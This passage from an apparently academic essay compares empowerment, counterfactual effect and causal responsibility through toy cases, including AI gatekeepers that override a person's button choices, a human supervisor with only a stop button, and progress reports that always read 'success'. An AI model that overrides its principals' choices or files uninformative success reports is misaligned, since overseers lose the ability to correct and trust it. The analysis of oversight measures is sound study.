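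Suppose the AI can instead raise the dam's gate to any of 31 heights, each causing a different flood. Counting the closed gate, it has 32 possible outcomes, or 5 bits, which is more than the resident has. But if every flood destroys the town, the extra 4 bits make no difference to the people who live there.

David Lewis's later theory of causation allows even finer descriptions. His original theory, based on but-for dependence, struggled with cases like Suzy's and Billy's rocks. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis instead asked whether a range of small changes to when and how the cause happens would change when and how the effect happens. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier, the bottle would have broken a little earlier, but a similar change to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. By this standard, even a gate that can only be open or shut gives fine influence over the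 flood, because opening it a minute later delays the water by a minute. Whether the gate counts as a switch or a dial therefore depends partly on whether the model includes details such as timing.

Lewis meant influence to define causation, but Ferreira Ruiz reports a broad consensus that the definition fails. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, compares objections by Jonathan Schaffer and Ned Hall. He prefers Hall's because Lewis could not answer it by tracing a chain of influence from cause to effect. If such objections succeed, an event can cause an outcome without influencing it, so an agent's inability to finely adjust an outcome is no evidence that the agent was not responsible for it.

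### Weighting an effect by value

We need to assign a value $v(y)$ to each outcome to represent that a flood matters more than an ornament, since adding more detail or more actions won't do this. The simplest approach is to compare the average value under the agent's behaviour with the average under the baseline. But averages can hide effects, as they did for the commute with the AI navigator.

A better measure pairs up the outcomes under the two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, and asks how much value changes within each pair:

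$$\mathrm{Eff}_v(P,Q) = \min\, \mathbb{E}\left|v(Y)-v(Y')\right|$$

Here $Y$ follows $P$, $Y'$ follows $Q$, and the minimum is over every way of pairing them. For the commute, thirty minutes is always paired with ten or fifty, so the effect is twenty minutes. If we replaced the difference in value with 1 whenever two outcomes differ, the formula would give the total variation distance. So the ordinary counterfactual effect already gives every difference between outcomes the same weight.

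Suppose the resident loses 1,000 units of value from a flood and 1 unit from an ornament facing the wrong way. The weighted effect is then 1,000 for opening the gate and 1 for turning an ornament. Weighted effect is the first measure that ranks the AI's action above the resident's by roughly the right amount.

The ranking depends on whose values we use. A farmer downstream whose crops are dying might welcome the water, and the formula would also show a large effect for the farmer. It ignores direction, so we have to report separately whether the change was for the better. Attainment avoids some of this dependence on values because it measures only whether a person reaches a goal. If we give a value of 1 to outcomes that satisfy the goal and 0 to the rest, the weighted effect is the change in the probability of reaching it. A person who wants a dry house has an attainment of 1 with the gate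 shut and 0 with it open. But someone still has to choose and weight the goals.

### A device with one possible action

If a solid wall with no gate replaced the dam, it would hold back the same lake, and without it the town would be under water. The wall has only one possible action, if holding back water counts as an action, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1$, or 0 bits. Its counterfactual effect on the town, compared with having no wall, is 1. The two measures disagree as much as they can on the effect's scale, because empowerment is at its minimum and the effect is at its maximum.

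The measures disagree because the counterfactual measure uses the wall's absence as a baseline, but being absent is not one of the wall's actions. If we added it to those actions, the wall's empowerment would rise to 1 bit, but the wall can't remove itself. That extra bit belongs to the engineers who decide whether to build the wall or knock it down. Similarly, a simple program that blocks every payment from an account has a large effect but no options, and whoever can uninstall it has the choice of keeping or removing it.

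Seitzer and colleagues chose not to compare their robot with a world in which it does not interfere, partly because some agents have no action that avoids interfering. Their score for such a device would also be 0, since they vary only the actions an agent has.

Lewis's concept of influence gives a different answer for the wall. A lower wall would have held back less water, so the wall influences the lake even though it makes no choices. Influence in his sense requires that the cause could have been different, not that anyone could have chosen to make it so. That makes it a poor guide to which agent is in control.

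### An agent that always does the same thing

An agent may also have many actions and only ever use one. The gatekeeper that always runs plan 5 at the eight-button panel could have run any of the eight plans, so its empowerment is 3 bits. But its action never varies, so its effective empowerment is 0 bits. If the person presses all eight buttons equally often, the gatekeeper changes the plan seven times in eight, so its counterfactual effect is 7/8 compared with the person acting alone.

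The person's effective empowerment is also 0 bits. By this measure, then, nobody influences which plan runs, although the AI imposes it every time.

Waters's distinction between actual and potential difference makers describes the problem. An actual difference maker, which is what effective empowerment measures, is a cause that varies within some population and whose variation explains differences in the effect. A potential difference maker, which is what empowerment measures, would change the effect if it varied. The gatekeeper is only a potential difference maker, because there are no differences from one of its days to the next to explain.

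*Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths et al., 2015) formalizes the same choice. It measures the specificity of a cause by the mutual information between interventions on it and the effect, and shows that this is not well defined until one chooses a probability for each state of the cause. The gatekeeper scores 0 bits if we give all the weight to plan 5 and 3 bits if we weight the eight plans equally. Empowerment uses whichever weights give the highest score. The choice also matters for rare disasters, because an AI that opens the dam on one day in a thousand has an effective empowerment of only 0.011 bits.

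This is a particular problem for AI systems that pursue a goal well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person who, once their goal is fixed, takes a definite action in every situation. Their actions then can't vary independently of the situation, so they send no information into the world. Rational pursuit of a goal tends to be like this, so the paper describes maximising such information and pursuing a goal as "opposite activities", because the first needs randomness and the second avoids it. An AI that imposed plan 5 half the time and plan 6 the other half would gain one bit of effective empowerment by being less single-minded.

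The gatekeeper scores 0 only when we hold its goal fixed. Suppose a developer gives it one of the eight plans each morning, all equally likely, and it imposes that plan all day. Over many days, its actions carry 3 bits. But those bits only identify the goal the developer set, so the score is 0 again once we know the goal. An auditor who had the AI's logs but not the developer's instructions would measure 3 bits and might attribute them to the AI.

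### Looking further ahead

One defence of empowerment is that we measured it over too few steps. A switch with important consequences usually opens or closes later options, and measuring over more steps should capture that change. Salge and colleagues give a similar reason for measuring empowerment over a sequence of actions, since a single step may be too short to reveal differences between situations.

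Measuring over a longer horizon sometimes works. Suppose an AI can connect itself to a factory's control system and then set ten machines to on or off in a single action. Over one step it can end up connected or not, which is 1 bit. Over two steps it can end up disconnected, or connected with the machines in any of $2^{10}$ settings, which makes 1,025 outcomes, or about 10 bits. The resident with the ornaments still has only 16 final arrangements, or 4 bits. The AI now scores well above the resident because the longer horizon counts the options that connecting opens up.

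Waiting longer does not help with the dam. The town still ends up either flooded or dry, so an AI with many chances to open the gate has only 1 bit over the final state. If we count whole courses of events instead, an AI with 15 chances can open the gate at any one of them or never, which gives 16 courses and 4 bits. But the resident, who can rearrange the shelf at each of those steps, then has $15 \times 4 = 60$ bits. The AI's three extra bits also come only from choosing when the flood happens.

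The connection gives the AI more options later, whereas the flood leaves other people with fewer. We can detect this loss by comparing the resident's empowerment with the gate shut and with it open, as Yang and colleagues did for bystanders. If the flood destroys the house, the resident loses 4 bits of empowerment. If it kills them, their empowerment falls to zero, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death. This comparison captures much of the harm a flood does, but it would miss a harm that left people's options unchanged, such as a poisoned water supply that caused years of pain but stopped nobody from doing anything.

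### Influence without control

Another defence is that the AI influences the flood but doesn't control it. The AI can release the water, but gravity and the shape of the valley determine which streets the water reaches, whereas the resident decides exactly how the shelf will look. On this view the measures don't disagree, because the counterfactual effect measures influence and empowerment measures control.

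The dam's operator permits a flood but does not design it. Biologists make a similar distinction between causes that permit an outcome and causes that instruct it. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) describes how the presence of one protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part. Biologists say that the protein merely permits this growth, and Calcott uses measures of causation to explore whether specificity explains the difference between permitting and instructing.

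The AI can choose whether the town floods, although the defence is right that it can't choose between floods. If we only care about whether the town floods, the AI's control is complete, because that outcome has two possible values and 1 bit is the most control anyone can have over it. On that outcome, the AI has 1 bit and the resident has 0. The resident had more control in the earlier measurement only because the outcome also included the shelf. Researchers also use the word "control" without requiring fine adjustment. Seitzer and colleagues define a robot as in control of an object whenever the object's next position depends on the robot's action at all.

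Comparing agents on the same narrow outcome therefore fixes this case, as it did for the toggle board, but it can't rank two switches that control different things. An AI that can flood a town and an AI that can turn off a fountain each have 1 bit of empowerment over their own outcome, and only weighting the effects by value distinguishes them.

People who supervise AI systems are often in the dam operator's position. A person who can only press a stop button or leave it alone has at most 1 bit of empowerment, however many actions the AI has. They have influence without control in the sense that they can't choose which plan the AI carries out. How useful the button is depends on what happens after they press it. If the AI is planning a journey, stopping it causes a short delay and prevents a bad route. If it is driving on a winding road, stopping it might cause a crash, although the person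 still has 1 bit.

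## What does chance do to each measure?

Suppose the person now has a panel with two buttons and must press one of them. Either button rolls a fair die, and a screen shows the number. Six outcomes are reachable and all are equally likely, so the outcome has an entropy of $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. But the person can't make any number more likely than another. The counterfactual effect of pressing one button against a baseline of pressing the other is 0, and so is the person's empowerment:

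$$I(H;Y) = \mathrm{Ent}(Y) - \mathrm{Ent}(Y \mid H) = 2.58 - 2.58 = 0 \text{ bits}$$

The second term removes the variation that comes from the die. Counting reachable options was enough for the obedient AI, where nothing was random. Here, the person's score would include variation that nobody chose if we used only a count or an entropy.

### Shortcuts that reward randomness

Channel capacity is hard to compute in large worlds, so some researchers who train assistants to empower people have measured the variety of outcomes instead. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) train an assistant to give another agent, the leader, more choice without knowing the leader's goal. They propose three measures of choice. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in a given number of steps. Entropic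 choice is the entropy of the state the leader ends up in when following its own policy. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Suppose an AI can set the eight-plan machine to "obey" or "shuffle". On "shuffle", the machine runs a random plan no matter which button the person presses. The person uses all eight buttons equally often.

| Measure | Machine obeys | Machine shuffles |
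|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 8 | 8 |
| Entropic choice | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Immediate choice | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 0 bits |

An assistant that maximised any of the first three measures would have no reason to prefer "obey". If the person always wanted plan 3, entropic choice would be 0 bits with an obedient machine and 3 bits with a shuffling one, so an assistant maximising it would take away the person's control to raise the score. Immediate choice goes wrong because it assumes that different actions lead to different states, which is false when the machine ignores the buttons. The shuffling itself does not inflate it.

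Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that entropic choice equals empowerment under the leader's own policy only if the world is deterministic. They calculate entropic choice given the assistant's actions, so an assistant gains nothing by picking a plan at random, because the plan is no longer random once its actions are known. This doesn't cover "shuffle", where a single predictable action by the assistant sets off randomness elsewhere. They accepted this weakness because they wanted an assistant that could learn by watching, and estimating the leader's empowerment requires a list of the leader's possible actions and a simulator to try them in.

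Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define empowerment as channel capacity but also compute a simpler measure. In their grid world, where an assistant can move heavy blocks that trap a simulated person, they sample 1,000 possible courses of events and take the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. They adapted this faster method from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, which introduced sparse sampling as a quick approximation for deterministic worlds. In Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player lands a spacecraft with help from a software copilot, positions are continuous, so counting them is meaningless. There they sample ten random courses of events and use the variance of the final positions.

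Variance has the same problem as entropy. The number on a fair die has a variance of 2.92. If a different panel let the person choose between 3 and 4, and they chose each half the time, the variance would be only 0.25, although the person would have 1 bit of empowerment and complete control over the number.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes the noise is the same in every state and small compared with the effect of the actions. The first assumption matters because total variance has two parts:

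$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid H]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid H)\big]$$

The left-hand part comes from the person's actions and the right-hand part from noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, it raises every state's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. If it varies, an assistant can raise its score by steering the person towards noisier states. One fix is to keep only the left-hand part, by repeating each sequence of actions several times and averaging its results. This correctly gives 0 for the die and 0.25 for the choice between 3 and 4, but it takes more computation and misses actions that change only the spread of the results.

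The proxy was still useful. Twenty people landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained to increase the variance, and 17% of the time with one trained without that objective. In the grid world, a person trapped in a corner reached the goal in 99% of trials with the variance proxy and 100% with the count, but took an average of 8.79 steps with the proxy and 5.24 with the count. These results support using the proxy where most of the variety comes from the person's actions, but they don't test it in places where the noise varies.

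### Would the other button have given a different number?

In the example with two dice buttons, the person might press the left one and see a 4 on the screen. How the panel produces its numbers determines whether that 4 is but-for dependent on their choice.

| Design of the panel | Chance that the other button would have shown a different number |
|---|---|
| One die, and both buttons show the same roll | 0 |
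| Two dice, one for each button | 5/6 |
| One die, with the left button showing the top face and the right button the bottom | 1 |

Opposite faces of a die add up to 7, so they are never equal. Under all three designs, each button shows each number one time in six. The counterfactual effect and the empowerment are therefore 0 in every row, while the chance of but-for dependence ranges from 0 to 1.

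No experiment with the buttons can distinguish the three designs. Each trial shows what one button gives on one roll, but not what the other would have given on the same roll. A million presses of each button would give us very accurate estimates of the two probability distributions, but these are the same in all three designs, which differ only in how the results are paired within a roll. Empowerment doesn't depend on this pairing because, as Salge and colleagues explain in their survey, it is calculated only from the probability of each outcome after an intervention on the action.

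We could open the panel to check for a second die. But if each die rolls only after someone presses its button, the right-hand die never rolled, and there is probably no fact about what it would have shown. The but-for test requires us to hold chance events as they were, so we would have to hold fixed a roll that didn't happen.

Experiments do set a lower limit on the probability that the two results differ, which is the total variation distance between their distributions, however we pair the results. The counterfactual effect is therefore the smallest chance of but-for dependence consistent with the experiments. An effect of 1 proves that the outcome depended on the action, but the outcome may still have depended on it when the effect is 0.

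Statistics can't always show whether an AI caused a particular harm. Suppose an AI system sends patients to one of two hospitals, each with a complication rate of 10%, and a patient sent to the first has a complication. If complications depend entirely on the patient's own physiology, this one would have happened at either hospital. If they depend on independent luck in the operating theatre, the patient would have had a 90% chance of avoiding it at the second. A court applying the but-for test could therefore find that the AI's choice caused the complication in the second case but not in the first. The AI's counterfactual effect on the complication rate is 0 in both cases. That is the right answer for someone deciding whether to change how the AI assigns patients, since no other assignment would reduce the expected number of complications, but the patient's family can't learn from it whether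 the AI's choice caused this one.

### Two switches and one lamp

A staircase often has a switch at each end that controls the same lamp. Suppose the lamp is on when the two switches are in different positions and off when they match. The person sets the bottom switch, $H$, and an AI sets the top one, $A$, each to 0 or 1. Logicians call this rule exclusive or:

$$Y = H \oplus A$$

The AI sets its switch by tossing a fair coin and hides the result. The person can't see the lamp or the AI's switch, and also chooses each position of their own switch half the time.

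Whatever the two positions are, changing either one would change the lamp, so each party's act is always a but-for cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1. But the lamp comes on half the time whether the person sets their switch to 1 or 0, so the counterfactual effect of their choice on the lamp's probabilities is 0 and their empowerment is 0 bits. The same is true of the AI, because the person's switch is equally likely to be in either position. Together they have 1 bit of empowerment, since someone who set both switches could turn the lamp on or off.

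Here, unlike with the dice panel, it is clear what would have happened otherwise, because the AI's switch has an actual position and we know how the lamp works. The person lacks only information. Salge and colleagues distinguish empowerment calculated separately for each state of the world from a "context-free" version that averages over states the agent can't tell apart. They note that the second can be 0 when the first is not. If the person could see the AI's switch, they would have 1 bit of empowerment. With a hint about its position that was right nine times in ten, they would have 0.53 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over the AI's action because in their model the person and the AI act at the same time, so their formula gives 0 bits for the hidden coin.

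Now let the AI act second, after seeing the person's switch. For either position, it can make the lamp go on or off, so it has 1 bit. If it uses this advantage to keep the lamp on, the lamp is on whatever the person does and the person has 0 bits. The but-for test agrees once we hold the AI's policy fixed, because moving the person's switch would make the AI move its own. (If the AI always left its switch at 0, it would still have 1 bit, but so would the person.)

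Chance can also protect a person from a hostile AI. Suppose the person wants the lamp on and the AI wants it off. If the AI has to choose without seeing the person's switch, the person can toss a coin to set it, and the lamp will be on half the time whatever the AI does. If they always choose the same position, an AI that knows their habits can keep the lamp off every time. The coin raises their guaranteed value from 0 to 0.5 but gives them no empowerment. It doesn't help if the AI can see the switch before acting.

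### A switch that sometimes fails

Consider a single switch that should turn a lamp on or off but does the opposite with probability $e$. The counterfactual effect of choosing "on" against a baseline of choosing "off" is the difference between $1-e$ and $e$, and the empowerment is 1 bit minus the entropy of the error:

$$\text{effect} = 1-2e, \qquad E_H = 1 - h(e)$$

Here $h(e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability $e$, as before.

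| | $e = 0.1$ | $e = 0.25$ | $e = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual effect | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Empowerment | 0.53 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Chance of but-for dependence, if each setting has its own independent errors | 0.82 | 0.625 | 0.52 |
| Chance of but-for dependence, if an error would have affected either setting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Noise reduces empowerment much faster than it reduces the effect. For a very noisy switch, empowerment is roughly 0.72 times the square of the effect, so halving a small effect cuts empowerment to a quarter. In the bottom row, noise does not change but-for dependence. If a fault reverses the person's choice, the lamp does the opposite of what they wanted, but choosing the other setting would still have changed the lamp's state.

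The effect and the empowerment shrink at different rates because the effect describes a single press, while the empowerment describes repeated use. If someone is equally likely to want the lamp on or off, they get what they want with probability $(1 + \text{effect})/2$. At an error rate of 0.4 this is 60%, a little better than luck. Someone using the lamp to send a message could protect it against errors by spreading each bit over many presses. They would need about 2 presses per bit at an error rate of 0.1, 5 at 0.25 and 34 at 0.4. The effect is usually the better guide for a one-time decision, because the person can't average out the errors.

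The two measures can even rank devices differently. Suppose an emergency lever works 40% of the time when someone pulls it and never goes off by itself. Its counterfactual effect is 0.4, less than the 0.5 of the switch that fails a quarter of the time. But it gives the person 0.25 bits of empowerment, compared with 0.19 for the switch. The lever gives more empowerment because it never goes off by itself, so an observer who sees that it has worked knows that someone pulled it. Someone equally likely to want either result would get it 70% of the time with the lever and 75% with the switch, so they should prefer the switch. A person who cared most about avoiding false alarms would prefer the lever.

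*Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control* (Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, 2013) applies empowerment to noisy controls of this kind. Its simplest example is a window with an "OK" button and a "Cancel" button. If "Cancel" acts as "OK" one time in ten, the user's empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.76 bits. If each button acts as "OK" half the time and as "Cancel" the other half, empowerment falls to 0, although the user still has two buttons.

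They also asked 12 people to steer a simulated car along a moving road on a phone. The car could move left, move right or stay where it was, and the researchers added noise and delay to reduce empowerment from 1.58 bits to 0.49 and then to 0.06. (They report these figures in nats.) People made fewer errors and spent less time off the road at 1.58 bits than at either lower level. Average performance fell with each reduction, but the reported tests found significant differences in steering only between the highest level and the other two. The study shows that empowerment tracks, at least roughly, how hard a device is to use. It doesn't show that empowerment does this better than a counterfactual effect, because noise and delay would presumably reduce both.

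People also reacted differently to losing control. As the noise increased, four of the 12 moved their fingers nearly 20% less, while three moved them at least 20% more. Noise could therefore change a measure based on actual behaviour, such as effective empowerment, both directly and through how someone responds to it.

### Acting before or after the noise

Suppose the switch has an error rate of 0.4, but the person now gets a second move, which always works and lets them leave the lamp alone or reverse it.

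If the person has to decide both moves in advance, the second one doesn't help. Whatever sequence they choose, the lamp ends up as intended only 60% of the time, so their empowerment over its final state is still 0.03 bits. If they can look at the lamp before the second move, they can reverse it when it is wrong and always get what they want, so their empowerment is 1 bit.

The first calculation gives *open-loop* empowerment, where the agent chooses among fixed sequences of actions. The second gives *closed-loop* empowerment, where the agent chooses among policies such as "reverse the lamp if it is off", in which later actions can depend on what has happened. Counterfactual measures can also compare either fixed sequences or policies. The effect of one fixed sequence compared with the opposite one is 0.2, while the effect of a policy of getting the lamp on compared with a policy of getting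 it off is 1.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's original definition of empowerment is open-loop. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes how Philippe Capdepuy later replaced mutual information with directed information so that the agent could respond to its environment. The paper adopts his version because it is more general.

The difference between the two versions can disappear if we measure a different outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure empowerment over the whole course of events, which here includes the lamp's state after the first move. For that outcome, the person has 1.03 bits whether or not they can look. An observer who sees the lamp before and after the second move can tell for certain whether the person reversed it, which is 1 bit of information, even if the person acted without looking. To find out whether looking gives someone control over the result,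 we have to measure empowerment over the final state alone.

Looking can restore at most one bit of control for each bit of information it provides. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets feedback remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best open-loop control can remove. In the lamp example, the error leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. Looking removes all of it, and empowerment rises by 0.97 bits.

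The same calculation applies to a person who supervises an AI agent. Suppose the agent carries out the wrong one of two plans 40% of the time, and the person can reverse the result after reading a progress report. Without the report, the person's empowerment over the final plan is 0.03 bits. A report that is always right raises it to 1 bit. A report that is right 90% of the time provides 0.51 bits of information about whether the agent has made a mistake, and raises the person's empowerment to 0.53 bits. A report that always reads "success" leaves it at 0.03 bits, however easy it is to reverse the plan.

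In their survey, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios but to greatly increase the computation required. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025), which shares two of the survey's three authors, argues that feedback matters in noisy worlds, because the open-loop version is likely to underestimate an agent's control when noise can push the agent into an outcome it can't undo. Someone crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind may fall at the first gust if they follow a fixed list of steps, but can get across if they correct their balance after each gust. An open-loop calculation would treat the far side as almost unreachable.

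Their alternative, process empowerment, measures how much control an agent has through its choice of whole policies. They derive equations for calculating it exactly, whereas earlier work on closed-loop empowerment relied on bounds and estimates. Process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment when the world is deterministic and the agent's actions are enough to reconstruct everything that happens. A fixed sequence of actions can then do whatever a policy can, because there is nothing unexpected to react to.

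Tiomkin and colleagues test process empowerment in simulated agents that move towards states where their empowerment is higher. The tests are a windy bridge, a hallway with obstacles and random disturbances, and a race in which another agent occasionally interferes. They report that process empowerment works better under noise than the open-loop version. The experiments are small, limited to discrete worlds, and designed to bring out this difference, so they show that feedback can matter but not how often it does.

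A closed-loop figure for a person supervising an AI measures the control they would have if they read every report and always responded correctly. People who skim the reports have less control than this, and those who never read them are in the open-loop case.

### Grading responsibility by the chance of prevention

Chance also complicates responsibility, because an agent may be able to make a bad outcome less likely but not rule it out. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, start with a yes-or-no definition. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it belongs to a group whose behaviour guarantees the outcome, and the behaviour of the rest of the group alone would not have guaranteed it.

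In their main example, two autonomous vehicles approach an icy junction from different directions. If neither stops, they crash. Braking fails to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. If neither car brakes, the crash is certain and either could have made it avoidable, so both are responsible. But if the cars had even a 1% chance of missing each other without braking, nobody's behaviour would guarantee a crash, and neither car would be responsible under this definition.

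Their graded version replaces the guarantee with a probability. For each group of agents, they keep that group's behaviour as it was and assume that everyone else does whatever makes the outcome least likely:

$$v(J) = \min_{\text{agents outside } J} \Pr(\text{outcome})$$

| Behaviour held as it was | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither car's | 0.12 |
| First car's only | 0.6 |
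| Second car's only | 0.2 |
| Both cars' | 1 |

A car's degree of responsibility is how much adding its behaviour to a group raises this probability, averaged over every order in which the group could form. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result. The first car raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if we add it first, and from 0.2 to 1 if we add it second. Its responsibility is the average of these increases, 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. The second car raises the chance by 0.08 if we add it first and by 0.4 if we add it second, so its responsibility is 0.24.

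The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to prevent the crash. The two scores add up to 0.88 because a 0.12 chance of a crash would have remained if both cars had braked. Each score is therefore a share of the reduction in risk from both cars braking, unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores, which would be 1 for each car if we knew that its brakes would have worked. If the cars had a 1% chance of missing each other, the scores would fall by only 1% instead of dropping to 0.

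When only one agent is involved, the graded score is how much the agent raised the probability of the outcome above what it would have been under the agent's best attempt to prevent it. Someone who turns on the noisy lamp has a responsibility of $1-2e$ for its being on. Someone who presses a dice button has a responsibility of 0 for the number, however the panel pairs its rolls, because the score depends only on probabilities and not on what a particular roll would have been.

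Mu and Najib also claim that responsibility can't decrease when we widen the outcome, if the wider outcome is avoidable. A simple case contradicts this. Suppose an AI driver can take one road where it breaks down half the time, or another where it never breaks down but gets stuck in traffic 40% of the time. Either problem makes it late. If it takes the first road, its responsibility for breaking down is 0.5 minus 0, or 0.5, and its responsibility for being late is 0.5 minus 0.4, or 0.1. These scores seem reasonable, because the driver could easily have avoided a breakdown but not a delay, so the claimed property is wrong, not the measure.

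The assumption that everyone else does their best to prevent the outcome is harder to defend. Suppose the bad outcome is the lamp being on, and the person and the AI each set their staircase switch by tossing a coin the other can't see. The lamp is on half the time. Neither could have changed that probability alone, but the lamp would have stayed off if both had left their switches at 0. The Shapley calculation therefore gives each of them a responsibility of 0.25, even though each has a counterfactual effect of 0 and no empowerment. This is reasonable if they could have agreed on a plan beforehand, but if they had no way to communicate, it makes each of them responsible for failing to coordinate with someone whose choice they couldn't see.

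## Does control mean having alternatives or settling the outcome?

Philosophers had a similar disagreement about moral responsibility long before anyone calculated empowerment. Most accepted the principle of alternate possibilities, under which a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) notes that everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" seem to appeal to this principle.

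In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) argued that the principle is false. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if Jones is going to decide on something else. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thinks that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he had no alternative. He adds that a machine could take Black's place.

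Suppose an AI monitors the eight-button panel. If the person presses any button other than 5, the AI runs plan 5 instead. If they press 5, the AI does nothing and the panel runs plan 5. The person presses 5 unprompted.

| What we change | What we hold fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person presses 3 | The AI's policy | Plan 5 |
| We remove the AI | The person's press of 5 | Plan 5 |
| The person presses 3 | The AI's inaction | Plan 3 |

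The top row shows that the plan has no but-for dependence on the press. Every button leads to plan 5, so the person also has 0 bits of empowerment. The middle row shows that the AI's counterfactual effect on this occasion is 0. By these tests, neither the person nor the AI controls the plan. But the press is decisive in the bottom row, which seems closest to what happened because the AI took no part.

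### Holding the AI's inaction fixed

The bottom row is the kind of contingency that Chockler and Halpern allow. If the model records whether the AI intervened, we can hold that fact fixed, change the press to 3 and get plan 3. The plan depends on the press without any other change, so $k$ is 0 and the person's degree of responsibility is 1.

As with Suzy's rock, one may object that this contingency is unreasonable, because a working AI would not have let the 3 through. If we disallow it, we have to switch the AI off to make the press decisive, and that one change lowers the degree to 1/2. If the model includes only the button and the plan, no contingency makes the press decisive and the degree is 0. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) applies the score to a revised definition of cause. The score still counts only the facts that we change, so the person keeps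 a degree of 1 when the model includes the intervention.

Joseph Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) restricted the contingencies further. We may hold facts fixed only at their actual values, so the contingency can't be that the AI was switched off or that Billy never threw. The press of 5 is still a cause of plan 5, because the AI's inaction is an actual fact that we may hold fixed. The AI being switched on is not a cause, because switching it off doesn't change the plan while the press stays at 5.

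This definition distinguishes the standby AI from the gatekeeper that replaces every press with plan 5. Both give the person 0 bits, and someone who could see only buttons and plans could never tell them apart. But if a person happens to press 5 at the gatekeeper's panel, the actual fact is that the gatekeeper replaced the press. With that fact frozen, every button leads to plan 5, so the press is not a cause by itself. It is only part of a joint cause with the replacement. (Chockler and Halpern's count gives the press a degree of 1/2 here, because it allows us to suppose that the gatekeeper stood aside.)

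The formula $1/(k+1)$ can't grade responsibility under Halpern's new definition, because nothing ever changes in a contingency and $k$ is always 0. One could instead count the members of the smallest joint cause. In the election that Mr B won 11–0, a cause requires at least six voters together, so each of them again scores 1/6. The person facing the standby AI is a cause on their own, so they would still score 1.

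Another of Halpern's examples weakens the case for the person. An engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the train did not take the left-hand track and then undo the flip, the train doesn't arrive, so the flip counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern avoids this result by adding a condition that excludes contingencies less normal than what actually happened, such as a train staying off the left-hand track when the switch points left.

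A working AI that lets a 3 through is abnormal in the same way. If we apply the condition here, the person's press is no longer a cause of plan 5. The condition also seems to rule out Suzy's throw, which Halpern wants to count as a cause, because counting it requires supposing that Billy's accurate rock misses. So the definition supports Frankfurt only if we are willing to consider a case where the AI fails to do its job.

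The choice of what to hold fixed about the AI also changes the person's empowerment. It is 0 bits if we hold the AI's policy fixed and 3 bits if we hold its inaction fixed, because each button would then run its own plan. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from this choice rather than from the difference between the two families of measure. We can hold the policy fixed to find out what the person could have obtained, or the inaction to help explain how this particular plan came about.

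### Objections to Frankfurt's case

Frankfurt's own argument is about what explains Jones's action. Black's readiness to intervene made the action unavoidable, but it had no part in why Jones acted. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons, so Frankfurt sees no ground for giving Black any weight in judging Jones. Uzquiano explains in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* that Frankfurt denies only that a lack of alternatives is enough to excuse someone. Frankfurt would still excuse a person who acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

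Some critics reply that Jones does have an alternative, because he could have made Black step in. Frankfurt accepts that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because of Black. Similarly, the person at the panel can bring about plan 5 with or without an intervention. If we count these as different outcomes, the person has 1 bit of empowerment, but still none over which plan runs, so they can't get plan 3 if they want it. John Martin Fischer called such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they are substantial enough to explain why Jones is responsible.

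Robert Kane and David Widerker attacked the prediction instead. Black must know what Jones is about to decide, perhaps from a twitch that has always come before one decision and never before the other. If the sign guarantees the decision, then the decision was already determined, and anyone who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility can deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign guarantees nothing, Jones could still have decided otherwise after giving it. Suppose an AI relies on such signs and misses one in ten, so that a tenth of all attempts to choose another plan succeed. The person's empowerment is then

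$$\tfrac{1}{10}\log_2 7 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

which is small, but no longer zero. Alfred Mele and David Robb answered this objection in 1998 with a case that involves no prediction. A second process in Jones's brain runs alongside his own deliberation, and will produce the decision at a set moment unless his deliberation produces it first.

The AI at the panel doesn't need to predict anything either, because it can wait until the person presses a button. That means the person could have pressed a different button, but the result would have been the same. The panel case therefore doesn't support Frankfurt's claim about decisions that a person could not have avoided making. It does show that an agent can settle an outcome that would have happened anyway.

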